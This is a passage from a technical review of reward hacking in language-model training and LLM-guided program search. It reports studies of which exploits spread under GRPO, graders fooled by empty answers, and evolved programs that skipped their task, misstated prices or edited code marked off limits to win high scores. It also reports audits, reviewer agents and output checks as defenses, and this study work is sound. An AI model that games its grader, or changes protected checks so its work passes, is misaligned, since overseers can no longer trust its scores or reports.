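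Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could bear more pressure. Making the optimized model larger, from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, hardly moved the peak. Normally distributed noise alone would slow the rise without producing a peak. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. They also warn that their models were too weak to produce adversarial failure, so the curves may not hold for stronger systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

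How much pressure a reward model can bear depends on how much data it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward they could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Their theory puts the achievable gain at the order of

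√(min{log M, K}),

where K is the KL divergence from the reference policy. Beyond K ≈ log M, further divergence brings no more real gain. To double the useful divergence, developers would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 12%. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted nearly as well as its square root, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The gold standard was again a model and not people.

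### Which exploits training picks up

p and f change during training because rewarding an exploit makes it more likely. An exploit might spread because the policy already produces it often, or because the grader accepts it readily. Three experiments from 2026 provide evidence on which of these matters.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems. The only reward came from a second language model that judged whether each answer was correct. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". They collected 14 such patterns and measured how often each judge accepted them. Because the model almost never produced these patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), they planted each one in the model's earlier training data at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or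 4%. They rotated the rates between runs so that every pattern appeared at every rate.

Before training, they calculated what they call each pattern's exposure:

exposure = responses per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge accepts half the time earns about 5 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of responses earns about 0.7, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

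An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the pattern with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, one that was more frequent and one that the judge accepted more often. Exposure predicted the first exploit in all six. Which exploit starts to spread therefore depends on both frequency and acceptance. Acceptance matters more later. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often displaced the first exploit, provided the policy still produced the more accepted pattern.

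These exploits took hold only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO compares attempts within a group. In a group of eight, a single rewarded attempt gets an advantage of 2.47, while seven rewarded attempts get only 0.35 each. An exploit that the judge accepts on a hard problem is often the only success in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. Training also tends to stall on hard problems.

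The same researchers also found that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs, while one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one of three. Patching a single flaw delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs where the researchers blocked the exploit that had succeeded before, another took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had.

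The experiment used one small model, and in the main runs the planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the examples. The unplanted model never developed an exploit in its 300 steps, so the results show which exploit wins but not how often one arises naturally. Lyu and colleagues did not test exploration bonuses, but by their formula, a bonus that makes rare outputs more common also raises the exposure of any exploit among them.

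Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, take differences in acceptance out of the question by assuming a grader that accepts every correct answer and every exploit. Let q be the share of exploits among accepted answers, which is one minus the honest share. In an idealized version of training with very small, exact steps, q grows when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

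Here s_H, s_G and s_N are the gradients of the log-probabilities of exploits, correct answers and rejected answers. The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it grows with q, so it does more to spread exploits when they are already common.

The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number for each of the three outcomes. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so training shifts the policy toward exploits exactly when they make up more than half of the accepted answers. It would move the ordinary repair task, where q is 1%, toward honest fixes, and the stuck task, where q is 91%, toward exploits. In a neural network, the outcomes share parameters, so the threshold can be lower. In one simulation, correctness rose when q began at 10%,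 rose and then fell when it began at 30%, and fell throughout when it began at 50%.

The researchers also tested a language model with half a billion parameters on a task of replacing digits by rule. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits. At first, the model gave a mix of correct answers, wrong answers that the grader accepted, and answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

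Moya and colleagues prove that the training record, however detailed, would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, so only information from outside the grader can reveal that some are wrong. They added audits, which separately check whether an accepted answer is correct, and used the results to push training away from exploits. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of test answers were correct, and auditing only a quarter of them still gave 95.2%.

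It also makes more sense to audit passes that follow many failures than to sample passes at random. In the mixture of nine ordinary repair tasks to one stuck task, with one attempt at each, only about one pass in 830 comes from a stuck task, so a random sample of 100 passes has an 11% chance of including at least one of these.

A third experiment changes the grader while keeping the starting model and the training settings the same. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. A language model graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the researchers had three stronger models check the criteria that the grader had newly credited. They counted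 a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

| Grader and subject | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

Here the outcome depended on what the grader accepted, although each combination was run only once. During training, the weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong grader. Its false-positive rate before training was only two to four times as high, so the initial error rates understated how much the two graders would differ under pressure.

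A better grader does not fix a poor rubric. After a model was trained with the strong grader on medical questions, judges using the rubrics preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to what an answer should contain, and under 9% went to correctness and things to avoid. In a case like this, f reflects an error in the objective itself, which every grader that applies the rubric faithfully will share.

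### Deciding when to stop

The training score doesn't show when to stop. In all four runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it peaked at or near the end, although the stronger judges' scores had peaked much earlier in the runs with the weak grader. The researchers suggest a signal that takes less computation than repeated checks by three large models. They show the model the rubric, sample answers, and measure how much less probability the model assigns to those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. But the signal uses no outside information about correctness, so the proof by Moya and colleagues rules out any guarantee that it will work with another grader.

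Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a stopping rule with a guarantee. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies. They measure a proxy's error as the angle between its direction and the true reward's.

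Training first moves straight in the proxy's direction. Eventually it reaches the boundary of what any policy can do, and then slides along the boundary in whatever direction still raises the proxy score. Let φ be the angle between this path and the proxy's direction. Each unit of movement raises the proxy score in proportion to cos φ. If the true direction may differ from the proxy's by up to θ, the path could be lowering the true reward once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

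(gain in proxy score) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's direction, leaving out any part of the reward that no policy can affect.

Training stops when the gain per unit of distance falls below 50% of its maximum if θ is 30 degrees, or below 17% if θ is 10 degrees. At a plateau the gain is roughly zero, so the rule would already have stopped the run unless the proxy were perfect.

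To use the rule, an engineer must know an upper limit for θ in advance. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from a more expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgment. Setting the limit too low can give a result as bad as using no rule, while setting it too high stops training sooner than necessary. The engineer also needs the action frequencies, which take a lot of computation to estimate in a large environment.

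In tests on small artificial environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the early-stopping rule. The rule prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the other four-fifths of experiments there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce the reward.

The claim that the rule picks the best stopping point also depends on the gain per unit of distance shrinking steadily during training. A search stuck in a local optimum breaks this assumption because its gains can resume after it crosses the dip. The rule still prevents a fall in true reward, but it stops the search before it reaches the better solution.

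## Widening a search loop when it stalls

Program searches respond to stalls with techniques from older optimization methods. Simulated annealing accepts a change that lowers the score by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a temperature that falls during the run. Reheating raises T again so that a stuck search can move through lower-scoring solutions to reach better ones. For Δ = 1, raising T from 0.1 to 1 increases the chance of acceptance from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 2.7. A restart discards the current solution and begins somewhere else.

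Amirhossein Rajabi and Carsten Witt introduced stagnation detection in 2020 to calculate when to widen a search and by how much. Their algorithm copies the best string of n bits found so far, flips each bit with probability r/n, and keeps the copy if it is at least as good. It starts with r = 1, counts failures, and raises r by one after roughly (en/r)^r failures, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. By then, it would almost certainly have found an improvement that needed exactly r flips.

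Rajabi and Witt analyzed stagnation detection on Jump, a test function where the search climbs easily to a local optimum and must then flip m particular bits at once. They proved that the expected number of tries is at most of the order of (en/m)^m. The best fixed rate does no better than that order, and choosing it requires knowing m in advance. The usual fixed rate of 1/n takes on the order of n^m tries. With n = 100 and m = 4, a try succeeds about once in 262 million at the rate 1/n and about once in 20 million at 4/n. Rajabi and Witt also constructed a function on which stagnation detection doesn't find a good rate.

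The calculation works because every bit flips independently with a known probability, so one can compute how likely a given number of failures would be if an improvement were within reach. Nobody knows the probability that a language model will make a particular change to a program. The systems below therefore use hand-chosen thresholds, and none has a comparable guarantee.

### How AdaEvolve responds to a stall

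*AdaEvolve* describes a search that runs several populations of programs side by side and measures recent improvement in each. When a new program arrives, the system computes δ, the program's relative gain over the best in its population, or zero if there is no gain. It then updates a running signal:

G ← ρG + (1 − ρ)δ²,

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gains fade. The probability that the next step explores is

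0.1 + 0.6/(1 + √G),

leaving out a tiny constant. In a dead stall G is zero and the probability is 0.70. If every program improved on the last by 5%, G would settle at 0.0025 and the probability would be 0.1 + 0.6/1.05, or about 0.67. Every program would have to double the best score to bring it down to 0.40.

Real gains are much smaller. In one circle-packing run, the best score rose by a total of 3.7% between programs 7 and 65. So the system explores about 70% of the time whether or not it is stuck, except just after a rare large jump. This part of the design can contribute little to the response to a stall, so that response must come mostly from the two levels above it.

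The middle level decides which population to develop next. It scores each population by its recent gains, divided by the best score in any population, and adds a bonus for populations it has rarely picked. If the best score anywhere is 100, a rise from 100 to 110 adds 0.1 and a rise from 1 to 1.5 adds only 0.005, so easy gains in a poor population don't draw the budget to it. When G is at or below 0.02 in every population, the system starts a new one from a randomly chosen earlier program.

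At the top level, when G is at or below 0.12 everywhere, a second model proposes new tactics. It receives the problem statement, the evaluator's code, the best program so far, and earlier tactics with their scores. The system then adds a tactic to the prompts, such as an instruction to use a particular numerical optimizer. In the circle-packing run, the score had stalled at 2.5414 by program 7. The system added a tactic of this kind at program 15, and the next program scored 2.6095. The run eventually reached 2.636, slightly above the best human result of 2.634.

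The two thresholds are surprisingly high. Steady gains of 14% per program give a G of about 0.02, which would count as a stall under the printed rule. The rule would also apply at the start, when G is zero. But in a signal-filtering run described in the paper, G was near zero early on and no new population appeared, so the software presumably applies another condition.

To see which parts matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and ran each version three times.

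| Version | Circle packing | Signal filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 2.629 | 0.718 |
| Fixed 30% exploration | 2.591 | 0.681 |
| Populations take turns | 2.618 | 0.619 |
| Always two populations | 2.619 | 0.551 |
| Always five populations | 2.589 | 0.609 |
| No new tactics | 2.521 | 0.548 |

Removing the tactics did the most harm on both tasks, which fits the arithmetic above. The 30% version is weak evidence for the adaptive probability because it mainly compares exploring 70% of the time with exploring 30% of the time. A fixed rate of 70% would have been a better test. The losses on signal filtering may also be slightly overstated, since the paper's main results give 0.718 as the best of three runs and 0.698 as their average.

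AdaEvolve did well against other searches. On 172 open-ended computer science problems, with 50 model calls each, it averaged 61.3 points out of 100. OpenEvolve, an open-source search with fixed settings, averaged 50.8, and a single call to the same model averaged 20.6. But on signal filtering with Gemini 3 Pro, AdaEvolve averaged 0.593, behind a rival called GEPA at 0.617.

### Rewriting the strategy or going back

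AdaEvolve responds to a stall with rules fixed in advance. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead lets a language model rewrite the search strategy, meaning the rules for picking parent programs, picking other programs to show as examples, and choosing between small edits and redesigns. Each strategy runs for 10% of the budget. If the best score rises by less than a threshold in that window, the model writes a new strategy, using a record of how earlier strategies performed and a description of the current population. The system checks that the new strategy runs, and it keeps all the existing programs when it switches.

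In a signal-filtering run of 100 programs, EvoX began by picking parents at random. At program 20 it detected a stall and switched to refining the single best program, which didn't help. At program 40 it began combining programs that were good at different things, such as smoothness and fast response, and soon gained 0.119. Switching to larger redesigns at program 60 added another 0.056, and returning to small edits at program 90 added 0.022. The final score was 34.1% above that of a search that kept picking parents at random. The switches at programs 20 and 90 both narrowed the search. Only the second helped, but a rule that always widens the search after a stall could not have made it.

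On the same 172 problems, EvoX averaged 62.6, about the same as AdaEvolve did in a separate test, so letting a model choose the strategy has not shown a clear advantage over supplying new tactics.

PACEvolve goes back instead. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve*, argue that failed attempts fill the model's prompt and steer it toward more of the same. Their system measures each improvement as the share of the remaining gap that it closes. When the score is an error to minimize, with a target of r, this share is

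R = (old best − new best) / (old best − r).

With a target of zero, halving the error gives an R of 0.5 whether the error was 0.1 or 0.0001. Unlike AdaEvolve's measure, R doesn't shrink merely because the search is close to its target, but computing it requires knowing the target. A moving average of R falls as the search stalls. Once it drops below a threshold, the system returns to a past state, chosen at random with a preference for early ones, and clears the later history from the prompt. If there are several populations, the system may instead borrow from one that has made more progress.

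Yan and colleagues tested these parts on recovering a physical equation from data, with ten runs of 1,000 steps for each version. Adding backtracking eliminated the worst runs but made the best ones slightly worse, because it left fewer steps for refinement. Adding borrowing between populations then improved the average without bringing back the worst runs. Backtracking is therefore more useful to someone who can do only one run than to someone who can do ten and keep the best.

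### What the gains cost

Most of these comparisons let each method generate the same number of programs, although more elaborate searches use more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per program. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 logged runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on five tasks with GPT-5 mini. Each program used an average of 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 33,900 with AdaEvolve. A program written from the task description with no search history used 4,000 to 6,000.

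When every method had the same number of tokens, searching beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on a geometry problem called Heilbronn, it won by 23% to 28%. The comparison somewhat favors sampling because it ended when the samples ran out, while the searches were still improving. The result also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, searching won by an average of 30% across three of the tasks.

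Independent sampling effectively restarts the search on every attempt. It is easy to try when a search stalls, and on many tasks it may do nearly as well as a more elaborate response.

### Whether novelty helps

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same search with 15 language models on eight tasks, including finding short tours through cities, improving prompts, discovering equations and writing rules for packing bins. On each task, every model began with the same solutions and produced ten new ones in each of 30 generations. The researchers measured a solution's novelty as its distance from the nearest earlier solution.

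Novelty did not predict the final score. Models that often beat the best score so far finished higher, but this is partly true by construction, since the final score results from those improvements. Comparing new solutions with their parents is more informative. Models that moved further from the parent did worse, with a standardized coefficient of −0.33. That coefficient shrank to −0.02 once the analysis included how often a new solution beat its parent, which had a coefficient of 0.53. Large changes therefore seem to hurt because they seldom improve on the parent. The strong optimizers refined locally. Novelty raised the chance of a new best score only when the solutions in a generation were close together.

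Zhang and colleagues also replaced some of the new solutions with ones from a model that was about as good without search but worse at refining. On a 60-city tour and a bin-packing task, scores fell steadily as the share of solutions from the weaker refiner rose. The effect was less consistent for prompts. Replacing a model changes more than how it refines solutions, so this is supporting evidence rather than a clean test.

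These results are evidence against asking for novelty throughout a run. They are weaker evidence on whether to ask for it briefly at a plateau, because nobody in the study asked a stalled model for more variety. A good refiner that has stalled may have run out of small improvements to make. The study also used models from the generation of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.

Two other studies suggest that a stalled search needs a relevant idea more than it needs randomness. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with a general prompt and adding specific hints when the score stops rising. A search for a way to spread parts of a model across processors stalled after 12 steps, and a hint about proportional allocation raised its score by 28%. A search for cheap ways to copy data between clouds stalled after eight steps, and a hint to send the data along a shared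 tree raised its score by 48%. Without the hints, neither search progressed further. But on a task of ordering database transactions, hints about batching led the search toward worse designs.

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, increased the randomness instead. They evolved programs that decide which stored intermediate results a language model can discard after reading a long prompt. The best rule they knew combined three measurements of how much attention the model pays to each part of the prompt. In four runs of 500 steps, they used 9 or 12 populations instead of three, and in three of those runs they also raised the sampling temperature. No run found a rule of that kind, although the programs could use all three measurements.

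They then rewrote the starting program so that its editable code named these measurements as required inputs. One run from this version used one of them and scored 90.1, close to the best rule's 91.2. The rewrite changed the information the model saw, but a single run is weak evidence that this explains the score.

### Exploits in program searches

Oved and colleagues also reran the best program from each run, or checked the logs, and counted the programs that had scored well without doing their task.

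| Task | What the grader accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering transactions | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Copying data between clouds | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Copying data between clouds | A plan that misstated its price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
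| Heilbronn | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

A rare exploit can decide the result, because researchers keep the best of many runs. If 2.5% of runs end in an exploit, as with the transactions, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 40 independent runs will. AdaEvolve's best transaction program appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of 5.06, but after the audit the factor was 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit.

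Two of the four high-variety runs by Poudel and colleagues also ended in an exploit. Their programs were supposed to discard most of the stored results, but a small edit had removed the code that cut the list to the allowed length, so they kept everything. Both scored 95.6, close to the 95.7 of a model that discards nothing. With the error fixed, they scored 68.2 and 27.0.

A later run of 1,500 steps failed more seriously. By step 1,073, it had found a rule that combined all three measurements and scored 90.7. By step 1,264, a program that kept everything had replaced it. This program contained changes to code that comments marked as off limits, a restriction the software did not enforce.

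None of the studies cited here shows that exploring in response to a stall raises the rate of exploits. Poudel and colleagues had too few runs to attribute the exploits they saw to the variety settings, and the run with the highest temperature produced no such exploit. In the audit, AdaEvolve and OpenEvolve both produced transaction exploits, even though OpenEvolve's settings stay fixed, while EvoX produced none in 40 runs. All three methods produced the exploit on the serving task. AdaEvolve's transaction exploit also appeared early, so it didn't need a long plateau.

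Widening the search could make it either more or less likely to exploit flaws in the evaluator. AdaEvolve prompts the second model to work out from the evaluator's code what is "*actually* rewarded or penalized", which helps it find both good tactics and flaws, though the prompt also asks for correct solutions. Picking parents at random, however, can slow the spread of an exploit, because a search that favors high scores will keep returning to it.

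A direct test would run the same search with its stall response switched on and off, using the same token budget, and count the exploits. A standard 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the exploit rate would require about 900 runs per version on the transaction task, but only about 90 on the serving task, where exploits are common. Oved and colleagues measured roughly five million tokens per run, so testing both versions on the serving task would take about 0.9 billion tokens.

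### Keeping exploits out of the search

An exploit does more damage in an adaptive search than its score suggests, because the system treats it as progress. Suppose a population's best score rises from a legitimate 4,300 to 21,277, the score of the transaction exploit. With ρ = 0.9 (an assumed value), AdaEvolve's exploration probability would fall from about 70% to 37%, and the population would receive more of the budget. The best legitimate programs on this task score about 4,400, so when the progress signal fades and the system detects another stall in that population, only a higher-scoring exploit can set a new best score. New tactics would then push the search to find one.

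Restricting which code the model may edit partly protects against reward hacking, and Cheng and colleagues recommend it. The software has to enforce the restriction. In the runs by Poudel and colleagues, OpenEvolve accepted edits anywhere in the file, and its default prompt didn't mention the protected sections. Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting any edit outside the permitted section and telling the model about the rule. A system that lets the model rewrite a whole file can get the same protection by restoring the protected sections before grading.

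Edit restrictions don't stop exploits in the code that the search is supposed to change. A scheduler can leave out 297 transactions without changing anything forbidden, so the grader has to check the output, for example by counting the transactions. Poudel and colleagues' grader now checks how many results a program keeps and rejects violations as invalid instead of giving them a low score. The graders for circle packing and Heilbronn already checked outputs, and the audit found no exploits in 240 runs on these tasks.

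Output checks catch only the errors someone thought to check for. The program that misstated its price passed the test for whether all the data arrived. Running it again produced the same false price, because the grader calculated the price from network data that the program supplied. Only a comparison with the original network revealed the error.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) adds a separate agent that reviews programs without relying on a fixed list of errors. After the grader scores a program, the agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. The system bars flagged programs from becoming parents, so they cannot pass their exploits to later generations. Ishibashi and colleagues found that more capable models produced exploits at higher rates, so the need for such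 a check may grow as models improve.

The reviewer can also make mistakes, and the search then selects for programs that it wrongly accepts. Someone should inspect a sample of the accepted programs, especially those that end a long stall with a large jump in score. The reviewer should also check a program before the system updates its best score. If a flagged program is barred from the parent pool but still counts as the record, every legitimate program after it will look like a failure, and the stall detector will keep triggering more exploration.

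## Adding entropy and novelty bonuses in reinforcement learning

A program search that asks for more variety usually leaves its language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a bonus for variety changes the policy itself, so its effects can remain in the model that people later use. The usual objective with an entropy bonus is

J(π) = E[r] + α·H(π) − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where E[r] is the average reward of policy π, H(π) is its entropy and π₀ is the reference policy. The bonus pays α per nat of entropy, and the KL penalty charges β per nat of distance from the reference.

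If β is zero, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/α). Suppose action A earns a reward of 1 and action B earns 0. With α = 1, the best policy picks A 73% of the time, and with α = 0.1 it picks A 99.995% of the time.

### Collapse and explosion

Entropy collapse occurs when a policy's attempts become nearly identical before the model has learned what it could. In the opposite failure, entropy explosion, the policy spreads its probability so widely that its output stops making sense. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recorded both while training a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool.

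| Run | Entropy control | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| 2 | Large fixed bonus | Exploded, and the output became noise |
| 3 | Smaller fixed bonus | Never settled |
| 4 | Clip-Higher | Collapsed, but later |
| 5 | Clip-Cov | Settled slowly from 0.73 toward 0.64 by step 750 |

The guide describes the third run inconsistently, once as a slower explosion and once as a return toward collapse. Verma's explanation, which fits both descriptions, is that a fixed bonus has the same strength throughout training while the tendency to collapse varies. A weight that balances that tendency at step 50 may therefore be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400.

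Clip-Higher and Clip-Cov change the training update instead of the reward. GRPO normally limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit so that rare tokens that led to success can gain probability faster. Clip-Cov, from Cui and colleagues' study of entropy, skips the update on the few tokens that narrow the policy most, which are those that are already likely and have a high advantage. In the fifth run, it skipped about one token in 5,000.

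The log is better evidence for stable entropy than for higher accuracy. The fifth run scored 66.7% on a trivia benchmark with about 36 questions, but two later evaluations with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%. The fifth run also used a different reward scheme, so any gain may not be due to Clip-Cov alone. Stable entropy also doesn't guarantee learning. When Verma trained a larger model to repair software, entropy at first fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and the outputs shrank to around four tokens. After several revisions, a run remained stable to step 146, but the model still learned nothing, which Verma attributes to tasks that were too hard for it.

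Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the range of usable entropy weights can be narrow. In a math model with seven billion parameters, a weight of 0.001 did not make entropy explode, but a weight of 0.005 did by step 40. Even when a plain entropy bonus avoided an explosion, it barely improved average accuracy on five math benchmarks, which was 44.5% with the bonus and 44.2% without it. Clip-Cov averaged 43.0%.

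Their own method reached 46.1%. It counts entropy only among the likely tokens, and only at the most uncertain positions, which are often sentence openings or words such as "then". It also replaces the open-ended bonus with a penalty on the squared difference between current and starting entropy, so the penalty shrinks as entropy approaches its starting level. Jin and colleagues used feedback similarly, switching on their bonus only when entropy was below its starting level.

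A KL penalty can also keep entropy up if the reference is more varied than the current policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found such a penalty more stable than Clip-Higher and temperature adjustments. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) saw plain GRPO collapse and GRPO with an entropy bonus explode. They applied a KL penalty only to low-entropy tokens and ordered the training problems from easy to hard.

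### What the bonus does to rare behavior

The effect of an entropy bonus on rare behavior follows from a short calculation. Entropy is −E[ln π], and KL divergence is E[ln π] − E[ln π₀], with both averages taken over the choices of π. Combining the two terms gives

α·H(π) − β·KL(π‖π₀) = −(α + β)·E[ln π] + β·E[ln π₀].

Now define a flattened reference policy

π_flat(x) = π₀(x)^s / Z, where s = β/(α + β),

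and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Since β·ln π₀ = (α + β)·(ln π_flat + ln Z), the right-hand side becomes

−(α + β)·KL(π‖π_flat) + (α + β)·ln Z.

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Adding an entropy bonus of weight α to a KL penalty of weight β is therefore equivalent to using a KL penalty of weight α + β toward the flattened reference. The best policy is proportional to π₀^s × exp(r/(α + β)). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives this formula in slightly different notation.

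If α = β, then s is one half and flattening takes the square root of each probability. Suppose the reference policy has two behaviors, with probabilities 0.9999 and 0.0001. Their square roots are about 1 and 0.01, so after rescaling, the rare behavior has a probability of about 0.0099. Flattening alone, before any reward is included, has made it about 99 times as likely.

The same arithmetic applies to the stuck repair task, if we treat each kind of attempt as a single behavior.

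| What one attempt contains | Reference | Flattened reference | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest fix | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 104 | 96-fold |
| An exploit that fools the tests | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 33 | 30-fold |
| A damaging action | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,042 | 960-fold |

The rarer a behavior is, the more it gains from the bonus. This helps on the stuck task, where honest fixes are rarer than exploits, and the honest share of passing attempts rises from 9% to 24%. Reward alone leaves that share unchanged, since honest fixes and exploits earn the same reward for passing the tests. On the ordinary task, where exploits are rarer, the honest share falls from 99% to 91%. Damaging actions gain most on both tasks, and the test reward discourages them only when they also fail the tests.

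The size of the effect depends on the ratio of α to β. If α is a ninth of β, then s is 0.9, and a behavior with probability 0.0001 rises only to 0.00025. Slocum and colleagues note that entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning are usually orders of magnitude smaller than the ones they study. But some researchers train reasoning models without the KL penalty, which makes s zero. The flattened reference then gives every output the same probability, however small the bonus is, and only the reward and the limited length of training keep the policy away from that uniform distribution.

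This also explains why explosion produces nonsense. Flattening acts on each exact output, so it favors categories with many versions, and nonsense has the most. Suppose the one sensible next token has a probability of 0.999, and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.001 equally. If we flatten these probabilities by taking their square roots, the sensible token has a weight of about 1 and the others a combined weight of 10, so the sensible token's probability drops to 9%. Jiang and colleagues saw this pattern in their exploded model, whose probabilities for the first token were nearly uniform. They suggest that one odd token then makes the next more uncertain, so the problem grows over a long answer.

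Flattening need not go that far in practice. Slocum and colleagues trained a chat model on human preferences with the equivalent of α = β. Its stories about a doctor varied more than those of a conventionally trained model, which often gave the doctor the same name. Raising the conventional model's sampling temperature to 1.4 also added variety but garbled more of the text.

### Adding the bonus only after a collapse

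An engineer can also save the bonus for a run that has already stalled. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, did this with a nine-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and inspects images, using up to 75 rounds of tool calls per task. Their system tracks moving averages of entropy, H̄, and of the score that a judging model gives the final answers, ā. It detects a collapse at update u if

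H̄(u − w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H and |ā(u) − ā(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

for several checks in a row. In other words, entropy has dropped by at least δ_H over the last w updates, while the score has changed by no more than δ_a. Lower entropy alone does not trigger the rescue.

The rescue restarts training from the last checkpoint before the collapse, which was step 20 in this run. It raises the entropy weight to 0.005 and cuts the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015. Tai and colleagues didn't want a strong bonus from the start, because the model already explores a lot early in training and extra pressure to explore could keep it from building on its first successes.

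After the restart, entropy eventually recovered, and the agent's validation score rose above that of the original run. At step 25, the score was 42.3% on a web-browsing benchmark with 75 rounds of tool calls. The agent's final score on the same benchmark was 35.7%, but with a limit of 50 rounds, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of the rescue.

This was one rescue, followed by only five more training steps. The restart changed both the entropy weight and the learning rate and drew new samples, so a restart with only the lower learning rate might have worked as well.

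The run provides almost no evidence about safety, since Tai and colleagues did not measure exploits or damage. Their trigger also depends on the judge's score. While a model is learning to fool the judge, its score rises and the rescue does not start. Once the exploit has spread completely, the score levels off and the case looks like any other collapse. Going back to a checkpoint removes any exploit the model has learned since then. But training resumes with the same judge and a stronger push toward rare behavior, so the exploit can return.

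### When a model finds the exploit first

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether entropy bonuses can steer training away from unsafe policies. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, into text. In some puzzles, the agent receives a visible reward while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

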